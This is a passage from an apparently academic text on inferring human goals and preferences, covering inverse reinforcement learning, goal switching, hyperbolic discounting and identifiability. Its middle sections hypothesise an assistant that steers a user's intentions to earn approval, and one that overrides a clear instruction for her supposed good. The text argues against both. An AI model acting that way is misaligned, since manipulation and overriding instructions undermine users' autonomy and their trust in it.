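P(actions, times | g) = ∏ⱼ π(aⱼ | sⱼ, g) × ∏ⱼ P(tⱼ | sⱼ, g)

The time factor is proportional to exp(−|t* − t|), where t is the observed pause and t* is the pause a simulated planner with goal g would need, measured on the same scale. The planner thinks longer when its two best moves look almost equally good.

A pause can reverse the conclusion drawn from a person's moves. Suppose the moves favour goal A over goal B by 3 to 1. The expected pause is 1 for A and 3 for B, and the person pauses for 3. The time factors are e⁻² for A and 1 for B, a ratio of 7.4 to 1 in favour of B, so the combined evidence favours B by about 2.5 to 1. Zhang and colleagues found that timing improved goal recognition on both simulated and human data, especially when the observer had seen few actions. The size of the improvement depended on how well the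 simulated planner matched the real one.

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, then asked how much weight people give to pauses. They recruited 100 participants and excluded five for abnormal responses. The participants first solved Sokoban puzzles themselves. On maps with an easy and a hard goal, they paused before the key move for an average of 2.8 seconds when pursuing the easy goal and 7.8 seconds when pursuing the hard one, so the length of a pause was evidence of which goal they were pursuing.

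They then judged which of two goals another player was pursuing. Before seeing any moves, they gave the easy goal a probability of 0.69 on average. This rose to 0.86 when the player made the key move after a short pause, but only to 0.75 after a long one. On maps where the pause might mean that the player was choosing between two routes to one of the goals, its length hardly mattered. They gave the other goal a probability of 0.58 after a short pause and 0.56 after a long one.

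Moves had a much larger effect. On another set of maps, a single move could raise the probability of a goal from 0.56 to 0.81 or lower it to 0.24. The model that best fitted all the judgements used a prior favouring easier goals and ignored timing, although timing did help on the maps with an easy and a hard goal. A machine could give pauses more weight than people do, but outside a puzzle it would have to account for other things the person might be doing, such as stopping in the corridor to read a message.

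Some of the puzzles had no solution, and participants took about 15 steps on average before declaring them unsolvable. When participants guessed another player's goal before seeing any moves, they only slightly favoured solvable goals. If the player then moved towards an unsolvable goal, participants still inferred that goal. An observer that rules out impossible goals would therefore miss what people are trying to do while they pursue one, which is when they could use help.

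### When the goal itself changes

In the replanning model, a turn in the corridor is a new plan for the same goal, but people also change their goals. Suppose each step favours one of two goals, A or B, by 9 to 1. After ten steps towards A, an observer who assumes a fixed goal has odds of 9¹⁰ to 1 for A, about 3.5 billion to 1. If the person then turns towards B, the observer needs to see ten steps towards B to return to even odds.

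An observer can instead allow a 5% chance at every step that the person has switched. If p is the probability of B, the observer first updates it for a possible switch in either direction,

p′ = 0.95 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

and then applies Bayes' rule to the new step. For a step towards B, this gives

new p = 9p′ ÷ (9p′ + 1 − p′)

and for a step towards A the two goals trade places. After ten steps towards A, the probability of B is 0.007. One step towards B raises it to 0.35, and a second raises it to 0.84.

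The table shows how the result depends on the assumed chance of switching. Each row starts from ten steps towards A.

| Chance of switching at each step | B after one step towards it | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

An observer who expects frequent switches reacts quickly but overreacts to slips. With an assumed switch rate of 20%, a single stray step makes B look most likely. With a rate of 1%, the observer ignores the stray step but needs three steps to become confident of a real change. Whatever rate the observer assumes, two stray steps in a row look the same as the start of a new errand.

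A constant switching rate is also crude, because people and animals usually change goals for a reason. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of switching depend on where the actor is. Each goal has its own reward function, and expectation-maximisation estimates which goal was active at each moment, much as it did for the hidden grip on the clay balls.

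The researchers applied the method to ten thirsty mice that roamed a dark labyrinth for seven hours. A port supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers did not tell the program where the port or the exit was, yet it found three modes of behaviour, which they named "water", "home" and "explore". Stretches of the water mode usually ended at the port. In the explore mode, the program assigned a mouse at the port more reward for leaving than for staying, which makes sense when no more water will come for a while. Simpler versions did not use the mouse's location to predict switches between modes, or its previous position to assign rewards. They produced many rapid switches and stretches of the water mode without a visit to the port.

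Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, study a simulated actor that can give up on a goal before achieving it. The actor heads for one corner of a grid and sometimes runs into a barrier. After one barrier, the chance that it gives up and heads for the opposite corner is 15%. This chance rises by 15 percentage points with each further barrier, up to 90%. Their program uses a small neural network to summarise the past, and its estimate of the actor's goal followed the actor's mounting frustration, which it could not observe directly. The number of barriers works like a rough measure of a growing belief that the goal is impossible, and Cohen and Levesque allow a person to drop a goal once they believe this.

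On the mouse recordings, the new program gave a typical move a probability of about 0.52, a modest gain over the 0.48 given by the method of Ke and colleagues. Mice cannot report whether they were exploring or lost, so better predictions are the main evidence that the inferred goals are real.

Sheng and colleagues also applied their program to recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The program divided the recordings into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and doing nothing. These are stages of a single plan, and a person who stops reaching for a cup and grasps it has not changed their mind. A change in the inferred reward can therefore mean that somebody has finished a step, finished an errand or abandoned a goal. A helper should treat these differently. For example, it can put the tools away after a finished errand, but after an abandoned one it might ask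 whether the person wants help. Reversals can also come from how people weigh delays, which requires another model.

Neither mouse study involved guessing goals as the animals moved. Sheng and colleagues' method requires complete recordings before it can infer goals. A helper could replace the fixed 5% with the switching pattern learned from past recordings, as long as the person still changes goals for the same reasons.

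### Little history and several possibilities

When someone changes goals, an observer at first has only a step or two of evidence about the new goal, just as it does when it meets a stranger. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, consider a robot car at an intersection. Another driver has just entered from the opposite side and may go straight or turn left across the robot's path.

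Each driver's best course depends on what the other does, so the researchers treat the encounter as a game. They look for objectives that would make each driver's path the best response to the other's, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Inferring objectives from paths in this way is called an inverse game. The standard method returns the single objective that makes the observed movements most probable.

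Suppose the driver's first few metres are 10% more probable if they intend to go straight than if they intend to turn. If both intentions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives going straight a probability of only 0.52. The standard method returns only "straight", so a robot using it would drive on. With the probabilities, the robot would slow down, because there is a 48% chance that the car will cross its path.

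The full distribution can also incorporate other kinds of evidence. If 80% of drivers who turn left signal beforehand, and 5% of the others signal by mistake, then seeing a signal raises the probability of a left turn from 0.48 to 0.94. Seeing none lowers it to 0.16. Jain and colleagues build a program that solves the game into a neural network, then train the network on recorded encounters that don't need labels for what the drivers intended. The network uses movements and camera images to generate a range of objectives the other driver might have, quickly enough to use while driving.

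In simulations, this led to better inferences and safer driving than the standard method, without making the robot less efficient. Images reduced the uncertainty further when the other driver's movements were uninformative or the robot had not yet seen any. But when the robot has so little history to use, much of its estimate comes from the prior. A network trained where few people turn left will be too confident that a driver won't turn left at an intersection where many do.

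### Intentions that the assistant can change

The robot at the intersection also affects the other driver. If it edges forward, the driver may give up the left turn and go straight, and the robot's guess will have come true because the robot acted on it. An assistant that talks to somebody every day has far more influence than the robot has on the driver.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her learn the piano. It could teach her, keep suggesting recordings until she would rather listen than play, or leave her to go on practising alone with less success. The value of each option depends on which intention we judge it by.

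| | Value to somebody who wants to play | Value to somebody who wants to listen | What she wants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach her | 6 | 2 | To play |
| Steer her towards listening | 1 | 9 | To listen |
| Leave her alone | 3 | 4 | To play |

On one view, the assistant should serve whatever intention she has in the end. This respects her ability to change her mind, but it makes steering the best choice, with a value of 9 compared with 6 for teaching. An intention to listen is easier to satisfy, so training on her final approval would reward the assistant for creating that intention, even if no developer wanted this. Hindsight feedback, which *RLHS* proposes, would not help, because she would give it after her intention had changed.

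Judging the assistant by her original intention makes teaching the best course and removes the reward for steering her. But it also ignores any good reasons she has for changing her mind. If practice hurt her wrists, or she found that she loved listening, an assistant that held to her first request would keep scheduling lessons.

A third possibility is to serve the intention she would have had without the assistant. This allows for changes she would have made anyway, but nobody can observe that intention, because she did have the assistant. A developer could withhold suggestions from a random half of users and compare the groups, but that would show only the average effect of the suggestions, not what this particular woman would have wanted. The rule would also exclude good influence, such as telling the cook that she had reached for the sugar, because she would otherwise have gone on believing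 it was salt.

The assistant could limit itself to actions that both the player and the listener would prefer to being left alone. In this example, no action qualifies. Teaching is worth 2 to the listener, but being left alone is worth 4. Steering is worth 1 to the player, but being left alone is worth 3. This rule is the safest, but it prevents the assistant from giving the lessons she asked for.

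Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to help people achieve the goals they most value, "rather than those we appear to be acting towards". These goals are close to the informed preferences that Gabriel considers. An assistant with this aim could warn her about her wrists, but it would have to judge what she values most, and if it were confident but wrong, it would still treat its judgment as a good reason to steer her. The researchers acknowledge that such help can reduce people's autonomy and call for their willing consent, but consent is a weaker safeguard when the assistant can influence that too.

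None of these rules is satisfactory alone, but how the assistant changes her mind offers some guidance. The assistant can openly tell her that her wrists are at risk, which gives her a reason she can check and reject. It has no good excuse for dropping the practice reminders and filling her evenings with recordings, because that changes what she wants without giving her any reason.

The agent should also discount approval that it helped to produce. Suppose that, without steering, 90% of people who wanted to listen all along say they prefer listening, and so do 10% of those who wanted to play. Her saying so would then favour an original wish to listen by 9 to 1. If steady encouragement gets 80% of the would-be players to say the same, her statement favours that wish by only 9 to 8.

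## Discounting and choices that people later reverse

A woman who buys a gym membership in January and stops going by February may have learned something, such as that exercise hurts her knees. But she may also want exactly what she wanted in January and have stopped because the effort is now immediate while the benefit is still some way off. In that case, an observer who treats her absence as evidence about her goals will get them wrong. To avoid this, the observer needs a model of how delay changes the weight she gives to effort and benefits.

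### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting,

d(t) = γᵗ

in which each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Experiments by psychologists and economists suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better:

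d(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + kt)

Here k measures impatience. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay halves a reward's value, while the hundredth reduces the remaining value by only about 1%.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, recall an example by the economist Richard Thaler. People who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 2 per day predicts both choices. Two apples tomorrow are worth 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, which is less than one apple now. A year ahead, one apple is worth 1/731 and two apples a day later are worth 2/733, nearly twice as much. Exponential discounting cannot predict both choices, because two apples a day later are always worth 2γ times as much as one. A person therefore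 waits on both dates if γ is above 0.5 and on neither if it is below.

The same reasoning shows why only exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent. If a person's ranking of two future rewards is never to change merely because both have come closer, one step of delay must cost the same fraction whenever it begins:

d(1) ÷ d(0) = d(2) ÷ d(1) = d(3) ÷ d(2) = …

If we call this ratio γ, then d(t) = γᵗ. Every other discount function allows reversals. But a reversal does not prove that someone discounts hyperbolically. Abbring and colleagues point out that changing tastes could also explain Thaler's example, and a person may be hungrier today.

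### Three people at the gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a small example with k = 1. A woman can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the result one step later. Going home is worth 0.

| | Reward | Weight before buying | Weight after buying |
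|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 1 | – |
| Exercise | −16 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Enjoy the result | 30 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Before she buys the membership, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it beats going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. Her choice depends on how she deals with this conflict.

- If she is resolute, she chooses the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. She buys the membership and exercises.
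- If she is naive, she works out the best plan afresh at each step and assumes that she will follow it. She buys the membership and then goes home.
- If she is sophisticated, she predicts her own later choices and does what is best given those. She foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy.

With exponential discounting, all three would do the same. Here the naive woman ends up with a total of −1, the worst of the three results by her own initial weights. When she pays, she sincerely plans to exercise, so an observer who asked her then would wrongly predict that she would exercise.

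Hyperbolic weights can be rational. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a theory in which a future reward has a constant risk of falling through, but the person doesn't know how large the risk is. If the reward has remained available for a long time, the risk is probably low, so each further step of waiting reduces the reward's weight by a smaller proportion. If the person's initial belief about the risk is an exponential distribution with an average of 1 per step, the weights are exactly 1/(1 + t).

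Under that theory, though, the naive woman would not go home. On reaching the gym, she would treat the fact that nothing had gone wrong so far as good news and give the benefit a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Exercising would then be worth −16 + 20 = 4, so she would stay. She goes home because her weights start again at 1, 1/2, 1/3 with every step.

### What their choices reveal about reward

Skalse and Abate next suppose that each kind of person sometimes slips, following the Boltzmann rule with her own way of valuing actions in place of the usual Q. An observer who knows a naive person's exact choice probabilities in every state can then work out how much better one action seems to her than another in the same state, and nothing more. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when

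Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ, where both Qs are her naive valuations. The same result holds for a sophisticated person with sophisticated valuations. Skalse and Abate have no exact result for a resolute person, whose choice in a state can depend on when she reaches it.

With exponential discounting, this leftover freedom is ordinary potential shaping, which never changes the best policy. With hyperbolic discounting it can do real damage, as the gym shows. To the naive woman, buying seems better than going home by 1, and exercising seems worse than going home by 1. With β = 1, she buys 73% of the time and, having bought, exercises 27% of the time. A quite different woman would do the same:

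| | Wants to be fit | Likes signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the result | 30 | 0 |
| Chance of buying | 73% | 73% |
| Chance of exercising after buying | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan with γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

The second woman enjoys joining a gym but gets nothing out of exercise. The first might welcome a training partner, while the second would find one a nuisance. An observer could not tell them apart, even with unlimited time to watch them and exact knowledge of how they discount.

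The sophisticated woman's preferences are just as hard to infer. She behaves exactly like someone who avoids the gym because she gets no benefit from it, with rewards of −1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the result.

Outside knowledge can help. Suppose the observer knows that buying is worth −1 and going home 0. Let x be the reward for exercising and y the reward for the result. The naive woman's two choices then give

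−1 + x/2 + y/3 = 1 and x + y/2 = −1

and the only solution is x = −16 and y = 30. The same knowledge does not help with the sophisticated woman. She expects to go home, so her decision not to buy reflects only the price, and y remains unknown.

Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity is general. Suppose an observer has unlimited data from a person with one discount function and wants to predict what someone with the same rewards would do under another. If the two functions weight the next step differently, then for any true reward function, another fits the data equally well but predicts different behaviour under the second discount function. The two reward functions can also have different best policies under exponential discounting. This holds in every environment where the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the episode ends. If the discount functions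 give the next step the same weight but differ at a later step within the longest possible episode, Skalse and Abate prove only that some environment has this ambiguity.

These theorems cover resolute, naive and sophisticated people. They assume a finite number of states and actions and a task that always ends within a fixed number of steps. Without an end, hyperbolic weights can add up to infinity, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The theorems also place no restrictions on the reward function. They guarantee that a misleading alternative exists, but they don't measure how plausible it is, how often it would mislead a helper or how much harm would follow. In the naive woman's case, knowing the price of the membership was enough to rule out every alternative.

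Even when a person discounts exponentially, an observer may assume the wrong discount factor γ. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a wrong γ removes the guarantee that the learned reward has the right best policy, but suggests that a nearly correct γ will presumably give a similar policy. However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the assumed model of a person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This can happen with potential shaping, because its terms cancel only if γ is right. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in γ can leave a large remainder. This too is a worst case, and a sensible limit on the size of the rewards would reduce the error.

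### Estimating a discount function from choices

If the rewards are known, an observer can estimate the discount function instead. Suppose someone is indifferent between 10 now and 15 in five days. This fits hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.1, because 15 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 5) = 10, but it also fits exponential discounting with γ = 0.92. A longer delay distinguishes the two, because to give up 10 now for a reward in 20 days, a hyperbolic discounter would need 30 and an exponential discounter about 51.

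Schultheis and colleagues extend this idea from separate choices to a continuing task. Their data are the times when a person switches actions. The observer knows the rewards and how the world works, and assumes a discount function with a few unknown parameters.

1. Guess the parameters.
2. Train a neural network to compute how valuable each situation would be, at each time, to someone with those parameters.
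3. At every recorded switch, compare the value of the old action with that of the new one. The old action was better just before the switch and the new one just after, so at the switch itself they should be equal.
4. Change the parameters in the direction that reduces the squared differences, and repeat.

They tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, an investor spends income at first and later starts saving it. In the other, the actor moves along a line to a small reward nearby and eventually leaves for a larger one further off. When they added random errors to the switching times, the squared differences were still lowest near the true parameters, and the suggested changes mostly pointed towards them.

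Neither task involved real people, and the simulated actors in effect stuck to their plans. The investor's move from spending to saving was part of the best plan from the start. Someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising has abandoned a plan, and the method would need a different model of choice to represent that.

### When rewards and discounting are both unknown

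Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs a known discount function to infer rewards. The method of Schultheis and colleagues infers the discount function, but it needs known rewards. Economists have studied what an observer can learn when both are unknown. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) prove in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that, without further assumptions, some set of rewards will fit the choices perfectly for any discount factor the observer picks.

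Suppose an employee takes an evening course 73% of the time when one is available. With β = 1, the course must be worth 1 more to the employee than an evening at home. The course may be a chore worth −8 that leads to a promotion worth 10 next year. If the employee has γ = 0.9, its total value is then 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1. Or the employee may give next year no thought (γ = 0) and enjoy the course.

To separate these explanations, the observer needs a change that affects the future payoff but not the immediate one. Suppose the promotion becomes worth 12 and the course stays the same. The patient employee now values the course at 2.8 and takes it 94% of the time, while the one who ignores the future still takes it 73% of the time. Economists call the assumption that the immediate payoff stays the same an exclusion restriction.

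*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) describes a case from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their medicines until the total cost for the year reached $2,510, then the full cost until the total reached $5,726. A patient who looked ahead would start cutting back as the total approached $2,510, while still paying 25%, but one who ignored the future would cut back only once the total reached that amount.

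Abbring and Daljord show that such evidence, in which the immediate reward is held constant, generally narrows the discount factor to a set of separate values, which may contain more than one. In one of their examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices equally well. The same choices can come from a person who cares little about a future that varies a lot or from one who cares a lot about a future that varies little. How much the future varies also depends on the discount factor, because next year's prospects include everything that comes after. Many researchers had assumed that this evidence yields a single discount factor, and some cited Magnac and Thesmar, whose proof uses a different restriction. That restriction compares the values of two particular sequences of choices and is hard to check in practice. Some simpler problems do give a single answer, including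 certain decisions about when to stop doing something for good. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead identifies the discount factor from assumptions about the shape of the rewards.

Discount factors also vary between settings. Abbring and colleagues cite an analysis of margarine purchases that estimated γ at 0.41 per week, which would make a reward four weeks away worth 3% of one today. Shoppers may well not look far ahead when buying margarine, but an assistant should not use that estimate to plan their pensions.

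People who overvalue the present are harder still to analyse. Abbring and colleagues study sophisticated people whose weights on successive periods are 1, αγ, αγ², αγ³ and so on, where an α below 1 reflects the extra pull of the present. Choices over two periods involve only one delay, so they reveal only the product αγ. A product of 0.72 could mean α = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, or the reverse. With three periods, a sophisticated person also responds to what she expects her later self to do, which can in principle separate α from γ. However, simulations gave precise estimates only of the product, because α and γ affect choices in nearly the same way.

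Abbring and colleagues think that people's willingness to restrict their own future choices may be better evidence. In the gym example, suppose the membership comes with a deposit of 2, which the woman loses if she goes home without exercising. At the gym she now compares −1 for exercising with −2 for going home, so she exercises. The sophisticated woman foresees this, and the full plan is again worth 1 to her, so she signs up. The woman who gets nothing out of exercise would still refuse, because for her the plan is worth −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The deposit therefore distinguishes two women whose ordinary choices were identical. An observer learns less by making the offer to the naive woman, because she expects to exercise anyway and sees no use for the deposit.

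### The planner and the person who gives up

Suppose the naive woman asks an assistant in January to make sure she gets to the gym, then one evening, at the door, tells it to cancel the session. Even if the assistant knew her rewards and her discount function, it would still have to decide which of her wishes to follow. Skalse and Abate note that when preferences are inconsistent over time, it is ambiguous what it means for one policy to be better than another.

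The case for the planner is that the woman wants to exercise at almost every other time. From one step ahead, a session is worth −8 + 10 = 2, and from five steps ahead it is worth about 1.6. It looks like a bad idea only when she is about to begin. She also asked for help because she wanted to get past that moment. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) discuss AI systems with a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty and care that a lawyer or financial adviser owes a client. They cite an argument that such a system may be obliged to correct a client's inconsistent choices. They also suggest that it could learn a person's rewards at one level of patience, then base its advice on the same rewards but with more patience, as a financial adviser encourages a client to think long term.

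However, the woman at the door is the one who has to do the exercise, and like the woman learning the piano, she may have good reasons for changing her mind. Her refusal is also her current instruction. Benthall and Shekman describe two legal views of loyalty, in which the agent either follows the client's directions or uses its own judgement of the client's best interests. They favour the second for AI systems, because people cannot give complete instructions to something so complex. But the incompleteness of people's instructions is a weak reason to override a clear one such as "cancel tonight's session".

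Planners can also be short-sighted. Suppose a loan buys a treat worth 5 now and costs 8 to repay one step later. With the same hyperbolic weights, the loan is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to someone about to sign. One step earlier, it was worth 5/2 − 8/3, slightly less than zero. The borrower gives in to temptation when she makes the plan, so an assistant that always sided with the planner would help her into debt. The January plan deserves weight because she made it when the effort was still some way off, not because she made it first.

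To advise with more patience, the assistant must take rewards learned from someone with one discount function and plan with another, a step that Skalse and Abate's theorems show is risky. The resulting advice depends on which rewards the person has, even though it seems to avoid taking sides. With γ = 0.9, the assistant would urge the woman who wants to be fit to exercise and would let the woman who likes signing up go home. If it has only watched them, it cannot know which of them it is talking to.

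When little depends on a single evening, the assistant should cancel the session and keep the larger plan open. Benthall and Shekman mention an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. Similarly, the assistant could leave the membership in place and ask her the next morning whether she wants the assistant to be firmer in future. If she then chooses a deposit, she decides how much money she will lose by giving up, and she can still forfeit it and go home.

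## Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even an observer who knew exactly how the naive woman discounted future rewards could not tell whether she wanted to be fit. Usually an observer doesn't know how a person discounts, what they believe or how often they slip, and has to infer all of this, along with their intention, from the same few actions.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, study what happens when these difficulties combine. In their example, Beth walks to a vegetarian café by a long route, although a shorter one leads there past a doughnut shop. There are at least four explanations:

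- She is avoiding the doughnut shop because she expects to give in if she passes it.
- She was heading for a noodle shop on the longer route and didn't know it was closed.
- She likes the walk.
- She took a wrong turn at random.

The method of Evans and colleagues treats all the unknowns together. Let R be the rewards of the restaurants, b₀ Beth's initial beliefs, Y her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k her impatience and β her reliability. Then

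P(R, b₀, Y, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, b₀, Y, k, β) × P(R) P(b₀) P(Y) P(k) P(β)

The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability to each combination of values. Evidence about one unknown depends on the others. Beth's route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she didn't. Similarly, the café's reward has to fit with her impatience. It must be high enough that she didn't go straight to the nearest doughnuts, but low enough that she gave in when she passed the doughnut shop on her way.

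We can compare the explanations with a simplified calculation. Suppose Beth takes the long route on three days and the noodle shop stays closed. Suppose also that someone with a reason to take the long route does so 80% of the time, and someone without a reason does so 5% of the time.

| Explanation | Before | After one day | After three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the doughnut shop | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
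| Wanted noodles | 0.10 | 0.29 | less than 0.01 |
| Likes the walk | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| No reason, wrong turn | 0.70 | 0.13 | less than 0.01 |

Three wrong turns in a row are unlikely, and Beth knows after the first day that the noodle shop is closed, so those explanations become less likely. The other two remain equally likely however often she takes the long route. If the doughnut shop then closes for a day and she takes the short route, the probability that she had been avoiding the shop rises to 0.82.

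### Doughnuts twice, café once

Avoiding temptation can also reverse the conclusion drawn from counting choices. Evans and colleagues consider a person who eats lunch at a doughnut chain twice and takes the long route to a café once. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Someone who wants the café but expects to be tempted has a reason to take the long route, and the same temptation can explain the doughnuts. A model that leaves out this bias infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café lunch as random error, which also makes its predictions of the person's next choice uncertain.

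A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even. It would be higher if the observer's prior gave a lower probability to large random errors.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants knew that the person had accurate beliefs and had twice seen the person go to the café. One group then saw the person set off towards the café but stop for doughnuts on the way, and the other saw the person take the long route around the doughnut shop. Each group rated four explanations, taken from the most frequent answers in a pilot study, on a scale from 1 to 3. The first group rated giving in to temptation highest, and the second group rated avoiding temptation highest. Wanting variety, liking a long walk and preferring doughnuts all scored lower.

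In the second experiment, participants knew nothing about the person's beliefs or past choices and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the stop at the doughnut shop and 40 for the long route. The researchers sorted these into categories such as "didn't know that a nearer doughnut shop was open" and compared them with how probable the route was under the model given each category. The top three explanations for each route were the same for people and the model. In both, false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation, which explains the routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

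The third experiment showed 50 participants the three lunches. The café was favoured in 54% of their answers, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is also less close to the model's 0.59 than it looks, because 54% is a share of answers and 0.59 is a probability. If every participant had thought the café 59% likely to be the favourite and picked the likelier option, all of them would have picked the café. Still, participants clearly weren't just counting lunches, or nearly all would have chosen doughnuts.

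### Random and systematic error

Suppose somebody values the café 1 unit more than doughnuts and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. They pick the café 73% of the time. After 20 lunches, the observed share is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and after 2,000 lunches by about one. Because the random error averages out over many lunches, an observer who knows β can recover the preference as precisely as they like.

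Systematic error pushes choices in the same direction each time. Suppose the same person has to pass the doughnut shop, and gives in and buys doughnuts two times out of three. An observer who allows only for random error infers that doughnuts are worth 0.69 more than the café, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.69) = 0.67. Observing more lunches makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe a similar failure in a 2017 essay. In their hypothetical example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last. Working has a utility of −1 for her, and an observer tries to infer the utility of finishing. After six days, a model that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it on the ninth day, the model attributes her behaviour to very noisy choices, and its estimate returns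 roughly to where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Their essay gives other examples of model misspecification, in which the truth is not among the possibilities the observer considers. An observer may think that someone who keeps forgetting and resetting a password enjoys resetting passwords. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no model of human choice will ever be completely free of such errors, however much psychology goes into it.

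### Wrong models that predict well

Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose somebody does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small mistakes about how the tasks lead to the goal would make it less accurate than the wrong one. The wrong model fails badly only when something changes, for example when a shortcut to the goal appears and the model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

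In real life, the way somebody works might reveal what the work is for, which would favour the right model. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but are still concerned, because researchers once wrongly expected language models built around the tree structure of grammar to predict words better than models that treated text as a simple sequence. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most on what a person values.

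An experiment shows how much success at predicting behaviour can differ from success at understanding it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to learn how a simulated actor plans its moves on a grid, and inferred the actor's rewards at the same time. They then measured how well each method predicted the actor's moves after the grid's walls had changed position, and what share of the available true reward a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred rewards. The table gives results for an actor who always chose optimally.

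| Method | Moves predicted correctly | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network that learned planning from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network that began with near-optimal planning | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planning calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that best predicted the actor's moves had learned almost nothing about what the actor wanted. Several moves were often equally good, so a method could identify the goal correctly and still predict the wrong move.

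In some cases, even perfect prediction of a person's behaviour would not show what they want. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. But he may be in denial about the risks or convinced that he would relapse, in which case a helper that kept offering him cigarettes would be serving his addiction.

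### The same person in different surroundings

When the observer does know how a person chooses, different surroundings can separate explanations that fit equally well in one place. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what is missing from a single environment. They assume that the actor follows maximum causal entropy with a known β, and that the observer knows the policy π exactly. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

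R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) ÷ β + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy, and v(s) is then the value of being in state s. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves one free number per state.

This is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. Potential shaping is harmless when each reward depends on the state the actor reaches. Averaging makes the reward depend on the current transition probabilities T, so a helper that uses this reward where those probabilities differ may plan badly.

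As with the employee's evening course, the missing number is the split between what an action is worth now and what it leads to. Suppose a woman on her way home can turn into a lane that leads to a market, and with β = 1 she does so 73% of the time. Turning in is therefore worth 1 more to her than walking on. If w is the value of the lane itself and m is the discounted value of reaching the market, then

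w + m = 1

Now suppose the gate at the far end starts to jam half the time. She knows this, and turning back costs her nothing. If she now turns in 55% of the time, then

w + m/2 = 0.2

and the two equations give m = 1.6 and w = −0.6. She wants to reach the market and dislikes the lane.

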